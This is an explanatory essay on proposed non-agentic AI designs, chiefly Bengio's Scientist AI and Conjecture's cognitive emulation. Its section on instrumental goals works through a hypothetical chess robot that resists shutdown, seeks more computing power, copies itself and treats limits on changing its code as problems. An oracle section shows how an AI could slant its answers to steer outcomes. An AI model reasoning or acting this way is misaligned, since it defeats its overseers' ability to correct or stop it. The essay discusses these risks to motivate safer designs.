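# Non-agentic AI: designs that separate intelligence from goals

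## What it means to separate intelligence from goals

Non-agentic AI refers to proposed AI systems that would understand the world at least as well as people do without trying to bring anything about in it. An agent is a system that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them. The leading AI companies build agents, which take a task, plan it and carry it out with little supervision. A smaller group of researchers would like to build systems that reason but leave the goals to people. Their two main designs are cognitive emulation and the Scientist AI. In cognitive emulation, the company Conjecture would copy human-style reasoning without the human drives. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero intend the Scientist AI to predict and explain without preferring any outcome.

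Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build an intelligent system without goals, partly because they use several different definitions of "intelligence", "goal" and "agent". At least one of these definitions makes intelligence without goals a contradiction in terms.

A present-day language model's goals, if it has any, come from its training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a very large body of existing text and, at every point in it, gives a probability for each word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers or attempts whole tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

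*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that only matches the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that reinforcement learning and similar fine-tuning typically make it so. But the people who wrote the text had goals, and a pretrained model given the first half of a con man's letter will supply a plausible second half. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, addresses this by separating the prediction from its use. The model is neutral as a predictor of its corpus, but anyone who samples text from those predictions and treats it as the model's own speech gets an imitation of an agent, which could be the con man.

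### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system chooses its outputs to bring about some states of the world over others. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

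Intelligence, goals and affordances can each be missing while the other two are present. A person with locked-in syndrome, paralysed but conscious, has intelligence and goals but almost no affordances. Bengio and colleagues put the affordances at zero, but many patients can still move their eyes and spell out messages, which supports the view that affordances come in degrees. A self-driving car has a goal and affordances, because its software is designed to favour arriving over crashing and can move a ton of metal, but it has very little intelligence outside driving and contains no knowledge of money, politics or persuasion. A pretrained language model with an internet connection has intelligence and affordances without a goal. It can produce the text of an email, and a line of code would send it, but nothing in its training favoured the email arriving over its not arriving.

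Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives the same division a compact form. A rational agent picks, from the set A of actions open to it, the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is a number for how strongly the agent prefers that outcome. A is the set of affordances. Intelligence corresponds to the quality of P and of the search through A for a good action, while goal-directedness corresponds to U. Real systems only approximate this formula. The non-agentic proposal is to build P as well as possible and supply no U. If U has the same value for every outcome, all actions score equally, so the formula gives no reason to choose one over another.

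A predictor can acquire a preference even if nobody writes down a utility function U. Bengio and colleagues contrast an ordinary classifier, which sorts cases into categories, with one whose developers have given double weight to one category. Suppose a classifier must report the probability q that a scan shows a tumour, and the evidence supports a probability p. Under the standard penalty, log loss, the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = p, so the classifier scores best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. If tumours count double, the expected penalty becomes −2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The minimum moves to q = 2p/(1 + p), and a case with even odds is reported as 67 per cent. There may be excellent medical reasons for this weighting, but the reported probability now reflects a preference as well as the evidence, even though it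 looks like a measurement.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three parts to pose a serious danger of escaping human control, so eliminating any one of them would deal with most of the risk. Fornasiere and colleagues make the weaker claim that removing one part substantially reduces the risk. This is easier to defend because in practice no part is eliminated completely. For example, an AI on a computer with no network connection can still influence its human operators through what it prints. The Scientist AI therefore restricts affordances as well as goals.

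Other researchers treat agency differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring it separately from intelligence, by how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference, and leaves open whether intelligence requires agency.

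Whether intelligence can be separated from goals depends partly on how intelligence is defined. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) uses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, a system with no goals has essentially no intelligence, however well it understands physics. Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as knowledge and reasoning, so the same system can count as highly intelligent if it predicts well. The choice of definition doesn't change what the system can do, but an argument that switches between the two will seem to prove more than it does.

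### Belief and desire

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between beliefs and desires. In the account set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs are supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match desires.

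Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration in 1957, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells it. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper finds that his list and the basket don't match, he changes the basket, whereas the detective would change his list.

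Action normally requires both a belief and a desire. Someone who walks to the fridge for a drink wants the drink and believes there is one inside. Without the desire, the belief would not lead them to walk there. A non-agentic AI would have beliefs but no desires.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject direction of fit as the way to tell beliefs from desires. On the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, to want something is, roughly, to be disposed to act so as to get it. This makes it hard to check a machine for goals, because a disposition can exist without showing in behavior. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet can want a yellow mango without trying to get one, because she has run out of mangoes and is not willing to go shopping just now. Similarly, if a system does nothing suspicious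 for a month, that is some evidence that it has no goals, but it is far from proof.

### The orthogonality thesis

The most familiar claim about how intelligence and goals relate in AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) as perpendicular axes of a graph, and argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. On this view, a machine could be far cleverer than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that counting sand is pointless and take up something better.

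In Bostrom's account, every possible agent has some final goal, and he did not argue that intelligence could exist without one. He describes intelligence and final goals as axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", so any goal can be swapped for any other, but the graph has no point for a mind without a goal. Even when he considers a system so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, he supposes that its builders could make it pursue any goal they chose.

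David Hume, whom Bostrom cites in support, made a claim closer to the one non-agentic designs need. He held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If belief and desire are separate, a mind with only beliefs is at least conceivable, but that leaves open whether a machine could come to have very good beliefs without wanting anything along the way.

### Why goals are the worry

Bostrom paired orthogonality with a thesis about instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made this point in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. He warned that a powerful enough robot whose only aim was to play chess would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it couldn't play without power. Suppose the robot expects to win a thousand more games if it stays on, and that an attempt to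 block the switch has a one in a hundred chance of working. Trying to block it is then worth ten expected wins, compared with none for allowing the shutdown, so the robot has a reason to resist even though nobody gave it a fear of death. For similar reasons, it would benefit from more computing power and from copies of its program on other people's machines.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom objected that the word suggests a psychological tug, and pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with most things people want to do. Engineers might hope to leave out drives in the sense of standing motivations, such as curiosity, that a system has without being given them for the task, but they cannot leave out instrumental subgoals in the same way, because a capable planner will work them out from whatever final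 goal it has. Self-improvement is one such subgoal, since a better game-playing program wins more games. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to keep powerful systems from improving themselves, because he expected a system barred from changing its own code to treat the barrier as a problem to solve.

The argument applies only if the system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and the system is intelligent enough to see how the subgoals would serve that goal. Even then, Bostrom claims only that such subgoals are likely across a wide range of goals and situations. If every outcome has the same utility, blocking the switch scores no better than leaving it alone. The main attraction of a system without goals is that its designers would not have to anticipate and forbid every dangerous subgoal, because all of them follow from having a final goal.

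### Four places for the direction

If a system has no goals of its own, something else must determine which questions it should answer and what happens to the answers. That direction can come from four sources.

| Where the direction sits | Example | What the trained model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| In the trained model | A language model after reinforcement learning | The knowledge and the preference together |
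| In a separate module | A planner with an explicit utility function, which consults a model of the world | Predictions of what each action would lead to |
| In code around the model (a scaffold) | A program that holds a goal, asks the model for the next step and carries it out | Answers to one question at a time |
| In a human | A person who asks for forecasts and decides what to do about them | Answers that the person may use or ignore |

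The arrangement contains no artificial agent only when a human does the directing. In the other cases the machine as a whole pursues a goal, even if the trained model inside it has none. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such use of the Scientist AI, in which a scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates what those actions would do. "Non-agentic" therefore often describes a component, and it helps to ask which one. The possible locations of the goal also differ in how easily a person can inspect them. An engineer can read a utility function that a colleague wrote out in a module, but nobody can yet reliably read a preference that training has spread across billions of numbers.

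### Oracles and tools

Proposals to keep an AI from acting are older than the present designs. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied the oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. It reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In terms of the three parts, an oracle has few affordances but may have any goals. Answering is itself an affordance, so a system that prefers some futures to others can choose its answers to help bring those futures about.

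Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought AI should be built without goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his May 2012 review of a charity concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, he complained that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it.

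Karnofsky wrote out the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky held that describing the tool as wanting something is a category error, and that there is no reason to expect it to deceive. He also objected that Omohundro's argument assumed agency. That seems right, because in the chess lecture Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal.

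Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year and criticized the steps that sound easy when described in English. One was the search, because no program can score every possible action for an open-ended problem. Computer scientists took fifteen years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own code, which is far more than looking up a route.

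Summaries also require a standard for selecting what to tell the user. The full reason for a chess program's move, for example, may be a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is near and certain, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Aiming only at accuracy would not rule out this answer if accuracy means how well an answer fits what happens afterwards, because the answer makes itself true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by the designers of the Scientist AI, addresses this problem by requiring that no preference about an answer's effects influence the answer.

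Yudkowsky argued that tool AI was not obviously the best plan, and that making it safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. He did not say it was impossible or even a bad plan. Karnofsky's case rested on the explicit condition that calculation and execution be separable steps, as he believed they were in nearly all the software of 2012. A chess program that searches a tree of moves and then plays one separates them. Bengio and colleagues describe another kind of program, a network trained by reinforcement learning to propose a move instantly, with the planning implicit in what it has learnt. Such a network produces no finished calculation for anyone to read. Its owner can still look at the move before playing it, which recovers part of what Karnofsky wanted, but training has already biased the suggestion towards winning.

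Eric Drexler later defended a broader version of the idea. According to Everitt and colleagues, he argued in 2017 that AI research increasingly done by AI tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent. They contrast this with the worry, shared by Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, that people will find agents too useful to resist building. They add that a system of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if no tool in it had them.

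## Cognitive emulation: human-style reasoning without the drives

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is a plan to build a capable system from limited parts, as in Drexler's picture of research done by AI tools, but it also requires the whole system to reason in steps a person could follow. It comes from Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced in April 2022. In a short February 2023 post, *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture said it aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, could do roughly any intellectual work that people do. An aligned AGI would reliably do what its users want, even when they ask for it badly. The builders of a boundable system know in advance the most it can do. Conjecture thought bounding a system would be far easier than aligning one, and hoped that bounded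 systems would then speed up alignment research.

The company said little about how to build one, because most other developers were racing to make AI as general and powerful as possible. Leahy, then its chief executive, gave a fuller reason in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He expected any early system of this type to be brittle, meaning that someone could remove its safety guarantees and often get a more powerful system. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy left outsiders with no design to test. The post set the goal of making the system human-like and understandable but gave no method for doing so. Most of what is public about the mechanism comes from Leahy's interviews and a software roadmap that the company published in December 2024.

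### Thought processes and "Magic"

The first of the post's five principles is to copy human thought processes rather than neurons. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "em" for a simulation of a physical human brain. People who consider ems safe reason that an em made from a faithful scan will behave as the scanned person would, so nobody has to understand what goes on inside it. A CoEm would not copy a particular person, so its safety would have to come from people understanding the system itself. Conjecture accepts either a neural network or ordinary code for a given reasoning step, as long as the step gives the result human reasoning would give and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

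The second principle is to minimise "Magic", Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Useful systems will need some Magic, so the company wants to use as little as possible and keep track of where it is and why it is there. Conjecture takes the programming language Rust as its example. Rust by default rules out a whole class of memory errors, and programmers must put any operation the compiler can't check in a block marked "unsafe", so they know where to look when a memory error occurs. The comparison is limited because an unsafe block is usually a few lines that an expert can read, while labelling a network of a hundred billion numbers as Magic only marks which part of the system people don't understand.

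Conjecture would like a machine to play chess well for the same reasons that people do, and chess shows how hard it can be to satisfy both principles at once. Engineers wrote out the rules that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used to evaluate positions, so they could explain why it chose one move over another. But it won by examining millions of positions a second, which no human does. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learnt by playing itself, has a neural network that evaluates a position in one step and proposes promising moves. This is much closer to how a grandmaster plays, but almost all of it is Magic. Conjecture also compares the two programs, but to concede that AlphaZero is stronger and in some sense simpler, and that Conjecture's own hand-built route to AGI will be slower than the usual one.

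A CoEm could copy only the part of chess thinking that players can put into words, such as "my knight has no good square", and leave the rest to labelled networks. Leahy suggested roughly this approach when Greenberg pressed him about science.

### Staying within human abilities

The third principle is that developers should understand a system well enough to predict, track and limit its abilities. Developers normally find out what a model can do after training it. Users were still discovering abilities in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, long after its release. Power laws describe how a model's average error falls with more data and computing power, but they don't predict which abilities it will gain.

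The fourth principle sets the cap at roughly human level because people have long experience of human-level minds. Laws, audits and management all rest on assumptions about how much one person can do. A bank can let a clerk handle money partly because a single clerk can forge only so many documents before being caught. Existing safeguards would cover an AI within those limits. Conjecture claims that people know roughly where human thinking works tolerably well and where the damage stays within acceptable limits. It doesn't claim that people are inherently safe, or that human thinking would survive a hundred thousand years of self-improvement intact.

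Conjecture recommends a swap test for telling a real CoEm from "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". If CoEms replace the people in any arrangement that relies on people, the arrangement should neither break nor behave very differently.

The test is harder to pass than it looks, because each CoEm can match the person it replaces and still leave an institution less safe. An insurer might require two clerks to approve every large claim. If each clerk misses one fraud in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If two copies of the same CoEm replace the clerks, each as good as a clerk, they will tend to miss the same frauds, so up to one in ten gets through and the second approval adds almost nothing. Conjecture could vary the copies, but the example suggests that human institutions are safe partly because people differ from one another, which studying a single reasoner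 would not reveal.

In a comment under the Conjecture post, the cryptographer Wei Dai rejected the premise that people know how to build safe systems out of human beings. Wei Dai argued that nobody seems to know how to design a corporation, let alone an economy, whose most powerful leaders don't behave like film villains, and gave the example of the race to build AI, which even organisations devoted to AI safety had joined. Wei Dai then quoted Conjecture's own statement that it was withholding details because everyone else was racing, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in human institutions.

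Wei Dai is right about the race, but the objection is weaker against the narrower claim that institutions can restrain individuals. Food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times, and most bank clerks don't steal. But a company that owned a million obedient CoEms would itself be very powerful, and the ability to read the CoEms' reasoning would not restrain its directors.

### Leaving out emotions, values and desires

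The fifth principle contains the claim that makes CoEm a non-agentic design. Conjecture observes that people are more or less "corrigible": others can correct and redirect them. Employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games in the shortest time, work very hard to lower an arbitrary number. The company expects to get this flexibility fairly naturally by copying human thinking. It also expects that emotions, values and desires are "mostly contingent" and "can be factored out to a large extent".

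"Contingent" could mean that human thinking would work with different desires, or that it would work with none. The examples support only the first reading. A speedrunner applies human intelligence to a very odd goal but still badly wants the record, and the worker wants the wages. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also supports only the first reading. Conjecture's post gives no experiment or argument for the second, and its hedged wording allows that some drives might remain.

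The claim looks more plausible given that Conjecture's developers would write a reasoning procedure with no desires in it, rather than remove the desires from a brain. Long division, for example, doesn't include a wish to reach the answer. A pupil may do it out of fear of the teacher, but the fear isn't part of the method. If scientific reasoning is a method in the same sense, a machine could follow it without wanting anything. Other researchers doubt that hard thinking can work without something like a reward.

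Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm is "not an agent" and has no emotions or personality. It carries out the procedures of science in a way that lets a human "inject the volition and the agency". He compared it to an exocortex, an external addition to the thinking part of the brain. In decision theory terms, the person supplies the utilities, while the CoEm works out the probabilities and helps search through the options. For example, a chemist might ask which of forty catalysts to test, and the CoEm would rank them and explain the ranking. It would then do nothing more unless the chemist asked it to.

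But drives also restrain people, which puts the fifth principle in conflict with the fourth. In a footnote, Conjecture lists limits from emotion, culture and self-preservation among the constraints that existing laws take for granted. A clerk may leave the till alone out of conscience, shame or fear of prison, and a CoEm clerk would have none of these. Elsewhere in the interview, Leahy explained that most people never pursue a goal to a catastrophic extreme because optimising is draining, and they stop when they have got far enough. He described a dangerous AI as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, without emotion, sleep or mercy, told to maximise money.

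Without the instruction about money, that is uncomfortably close to a description of a thousand CoEms. Leahy's position implies that the instruction makes the difference, since a reasoner with no aim has nothing to be ruthless about. Safety then depends heavily on whoever gives the instructions, and Leahy warned that the protection fails if someone replaces that person with a loop of code. It also depends on the user's ability to follow what the system is doing.

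### Why human science might fit on paper

Leahy's case for a copyable human method starts with his own computer. He doesn't fully understand how it works, yet hundreds of thousands of people at companies such as Apple, TSMC and Foxconn built it together, which they could do only by explaining things to one another. He told Clearer Thinking that, with enough patience, he could get the processor's blueprint from an engineer, learn the physics of transistors from a book and read the operating system's source code. He would never come across a part that a black box had produced and nobody could explain.

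People could share these explanations only through very narrow channels. They hold about seven things in short-term memory, use imprecise words, and turn to paper for sums with more than five digits. What happens inside the brain may be far richer. Leahy pictured intuition as enormous arrays of numbers that encode countless tiny rules of thumb. But a scientist has to put the result into sentences, drawings or equations before a colleague can use it. A species with a hive mind might do science by sharing whole arrays. Humans can't, so their procedure for teaching, checking and combining results must be simple enough to express in language, which means programmers should be able to write it down.

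Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and produce the step-by-step version only when they have to convince others. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing human intuition cleanly would take about fifty years of research, and proposed using large language models for that part, because they already capture most of what a CoEm would need. But he thought people overrate the lone genius, and that most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and in institutions. He was not fully confident that the approach would work as he described it.

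The inference from narrow channels to a simple method has a weakness. A message can be short because the reader's brain supplies the rest. For example, a recipe can say "fry the onions until golden" because the cook already knows what frying and golden look like. In a CoEm, a language model would have to supply the rest wherever a human reader would have used judgement, and each time it did, some Magic would get back in. Leahy and Alfour observed in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024) that mathematicians pass on their techniques for finding proofs mostly by word of mouth, even though mathematics is the most explicit of the sciences. Word of mouth is still a narrow channel, which fits Leahy's argument, but it works through questions and corrections between two people who both have mathematical intuition. Nobody has yet shown how much of these techniques could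 be conveyed in writing.

### A program with its reasons attached

Leahy's main example was a user who can't code asking for a program. A landlord, for instance, might want one that emails any tenant whose rent is more than a week late.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, would return some code. The landlord can't tell whether it does what he asked, does something else or hides a malicious instruction. If he asks for an explanation, he will get a plausible one, but the model writes it as new text, without access to the computation that produced the code. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, the model often gives a completely different one. Newer models commonly write out their reasoning before they answer, so their stated reasons are no longer all produced after the answer, but much of the computation still happens inside the network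 between one written word and the next.

A CoEm would return the code together with a causal trace, a record of the decisions that led to the code and the evidence and logic behind each one. The landlord's trace might read as follows.

1. The request says "more than a week late", which the system reads as more than seven days after the due date.
2. The due date is the first of the month, according to the standard lease.
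3. Payments come from the bank's monthly file, and the system matches each one to a tenant by name.
4. Five lines of code compare the dates and pick out the late tenants.
5. In a trial with three invented tenants, only the one who was nine days late got an email.

The landlord opens step 2, sees the clause that the system relied on, and remembers that he has let one tenant pay on the tenth. He corrects the step, and the system redoes everything that depended on it. He has found a mistake in a program without reading any code. His correction also shows that the trace is causal. Changing step 2 changes the program because step 2 helped produce it, whereas editing GPT-4's explanation would leave the code unchanged.

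The landlord learns less from opening step 3. The bank file shows a payment from "J Okafor Ltd", and a neural network judged that this was the tenant Joy Okafor. He can see the program's question to the network and the network's answer, which the trace can label as Magic, but the trace contains no reasons for that answer. He can only check it against other information, such as whether the amount equals her rent.

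The size of a trace is another difficulty. A realistic program might rest on two hundred decisions. If one of them is wrong, a user who checks twenty at random has a one in ten chance of finding it. Leahy said of his own computer that following the whole chain would take a massive amount of work, which nobody would want to do in every situation. A trace still lets a suspicious user choose which decisions to check, and it lets an investigator find out afterwards what went wrong. GPT-4's users have neither option. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) promised more than this, namely guarantees about what a system will do and why.

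### How high the human level goes

Leahy first summed up CoEm for Greenberg as building systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg pointed out that software has long outdone people in some ways. Deep Blue played better chess, for example, and ChatGPT has read more. Leahy then said instead that a CoEm "solves problems the way humans solve them". It might still outperform people, for example because it never sleeps. The new wording limits the kind of step the system may take, but not how far it can get by taking very many of them.

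Leahy told Clearer Thinking that CoEms as a whole couldn't invent a technology that von Neumann couldn't have invented. The user would gain the equivalent of a thousand extra human-level workers rather than becoming a single mind a thousand times smarter. But this limit fits poorly with his account of science, in which most thinking happens between people. If so, a group can invent what no member could, as he says happened with the modern computer. A thousand CoEms that shared their results would be such a group. If each worked at ten times human speed, they would do ten thousand person-years of thinking in a year, about as much as a very large laboratory. With a million copies, no existing institution would be a useful comparison. Even if a human could have taken every step, the results could lie far outside the range that human laws assume.

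Nobody has demonstrated that such a limit would hold either. In an April 2023 video interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*, Leahy said he expected it to be straightforward to make a CoEm superhuman by changing some variables, after which the safety argument would no longer work. Safety would therefore depend on the owner choosing to keep the limit in place.

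The owner would also need a way to tell how close a system is to the cap. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, a 2026 interview, Leahy said that there is no good way to compare the intelligence of two very different minds, and no scientific theory that explains tools well. This problem might be smaller for a CoEm, since it reasons as people do. But its intuitive steps would run on language models, whose logic Conjecture itself describes as "entirely different from how humans think". The comparison would therefore be more reliable for the written procedure than for the networks, where unexpected abilities are most likely to appear.

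### From proposal to software

By July 2023, Conjecture was presenting CoEm as a way of building software. Its introduction lists four things to avoid: uncapped scaling, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and end-to-end optimisation, in which training shapes a single policy that goes from situation to action. Conjecture calls gradient descent, the standard training method, a great way to learn about the world, but warns that a policy trained end to end gets its goals from a process nobody understands. This is its most direct reason for expecting a CoEm to lack goals of its own, since training would produce only the components and people would write the procedure that connects them.

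Leahy and Alfour, who discuss the engineering in more detail, define a cognitive program as anything you could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. Most companies rely on such instructions, but ordinary code has no command for "sort these complaints by how angry the customer sounds". Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is the last of the five phases in their roadmap.

| Phase | What it would add | State in December 2024 |
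|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Tactics, a platform for writing and running programs that call language models | Open for people to try |
| Language | CTAC, a programming language with those calls built in | "Early proof of concept" |
| Horizontal scaling | A wider range of tasks, from reusable pieces of readable code | Some debugging tools in house, not ready for wider release |
| Vertical scaling | Harder tasks, from models whose makers know what each has learnt | Internal research on fine-tuning |
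| Cognitive emulation | Programs that copy human ways of solving problems | Some work done, details withheld |

CTAC is inspired by Ltac, a language for telling the proof-checking program Coq how to search for a proof. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and, if the step fails, restores the proof to its previous state. Leahy and Alfour want equally simple commands for programs that consult language models. One would check the recent trace and, if something seems wrong, halt until a person has examined it. Another, "reify", would distil a trace into a reusable program.

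An early inspiration for this approach was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, called skills, that ordinary software runs. The system learns by adding skills to a library of code that people can read, and new skills can call old ones. GPT-4 itself does not change. A developer can review a skill before it runs, pause it while it runs or study the record afterwards.

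Voyager is the best concrete support for the idea that a system can gain abilities without gaining Magic, but it also shows how the idea can go wrong. One run produced sensible skills such as "craftChest" but also narrow ones such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Anyone can read each of these, but a library with a hundred thousand of them would be nearly as hard to understand as a neural network. Leahy and Alfour call preventing this the key problem of their third phase. Voyager is also an agent despite its readable skills, because it keeps setting itself new tasks and carrying them out, whereas a non-agentic system would need a person to decide what the skills are for.

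The fourth phase deals with the Magic inside language models. Leahy and Alfour would like to build an "Empty Language Model", which learns patterns first and facts only later. Its makers would add the facts one by one and check what the model had concluded from each. They could then notice, for example, if a model they were teaching to program had also picked up human psychology from programmers' comments. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one, so its researchers worked on fine-tuning, the further training of existing models.

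Without such a model, the intuitive steps have to run on existing language models, and Tactics lets its users switch between providers. Many of these models were trained with reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues expect to produce goals. If they are right, a program written in Tactics may contain a component with goals, even though the programmer left desires out of the procedure. The roadmap offers no way to remove desires from a language model, so the protection would come from asking that component narrow questions and checking its answers.

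Leahy and Alfour reported a fair amount of work on the fifth phase, but they left explaining what human cognition is, and how to achieve it, for "another day". Little has become public since. Conjecture's *Tactics*, an undated product page, calls the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation", says customers can review every step, and invites new partners, but gives no test results. Conjecture has publicly shown a set of tools for writing programs around language models, but not a complete CoEm, a measurement of how faithful a causal trace is, or a trial of the swap test. Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for laws to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

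## The Scientist AI: a predictor with no stake in the outcome

A cognitive emulation would have to run its intuitive steps on existing language models, which may have picked up goals in training. Bengio and his colleagues would rather train a different kind of network from the start. The trained part of their Scientist AI, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". If a user adds conditions, such as a forecast from the day before, the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true given those conditions.

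Language models also calculate probabilities, but for words. Some people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model that predicts text well will give "Sydney" some probability after "The capital of Australia is". It also has to divide its probability among different ways of describing the same event, such as "it rained", "we had rain" and "it was wet out", and the probability of each depends partly on the writer's style. The Predictor should estimate the probability that it rained, regardless of how someone would word it.

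### The plan of February 2025

Bengio and colleagues first divided the work between two parts. A world model would write theories that explain the observations by causes and effects, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Bayes' rule gives each theory its weight:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the theory's probability given the evidence. P(theory) is the prior, which favours short theories. In the usual version, it halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the probability, and reaches the same posterior only if it makes the data about a thousand times more probable.

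The inference machine averages over the theories instead of picking one. Suppose two equally simple theories about a new drug fit the trial results equally well. Under the first, the drug never harms the liver, and under the second, it has a 40 per cent chance of doing so. The machine's estimate is the average, 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep both theories, since either explains the data, and a network that learned only the first would put the risk at zero.

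The design separates the world model from the inference machine because rules usually take much less space to write down than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman because it could practise on as many games as it needed, all generated from the rules. A world model could likewise generate any number of invented cases for the inference machine to practise on, so its accuracy would depend more on computing power than on the supply of real data. This works only if the world model's theories are good, because an inference machine that practises on a wrong theory will learn that theory's mistakes.

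Bengio and colleagues suggested finding the theories with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score instead of looking only for the best one. If the score were the posterior probability, a theory twice as probable as another would turn up twice as often. They acknowledged that researchers had so far used these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

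Fornasiere and colleagues later described the two parts as a generator, which may speculate freely, and an estimator, which must be neutral. In the formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the Explainer is the generator and the Predictor is the estimator.

| | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What answers questions | Inference machine | Predictor |
| What supplies explanations | World model, which writes causal theories | Explainer, which proposes relevant statements |
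| What the answering network learns from | Largely invented cases generated from the theories | Labelled records, and unobserved facts that would explain them |
| When the system withholds an answer | The estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit | Answering would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more |

The biggest change is in the order of learning. In the 2025 design, the theories came first and the answering network learnt from them. In the newer design, the Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records, and nobody needs to extract a complete written theory. The mathematics still defines the right answer as an average over all causal theories. Labelling the records is now a separate stage before prediction and deployment.

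### Recording who said what

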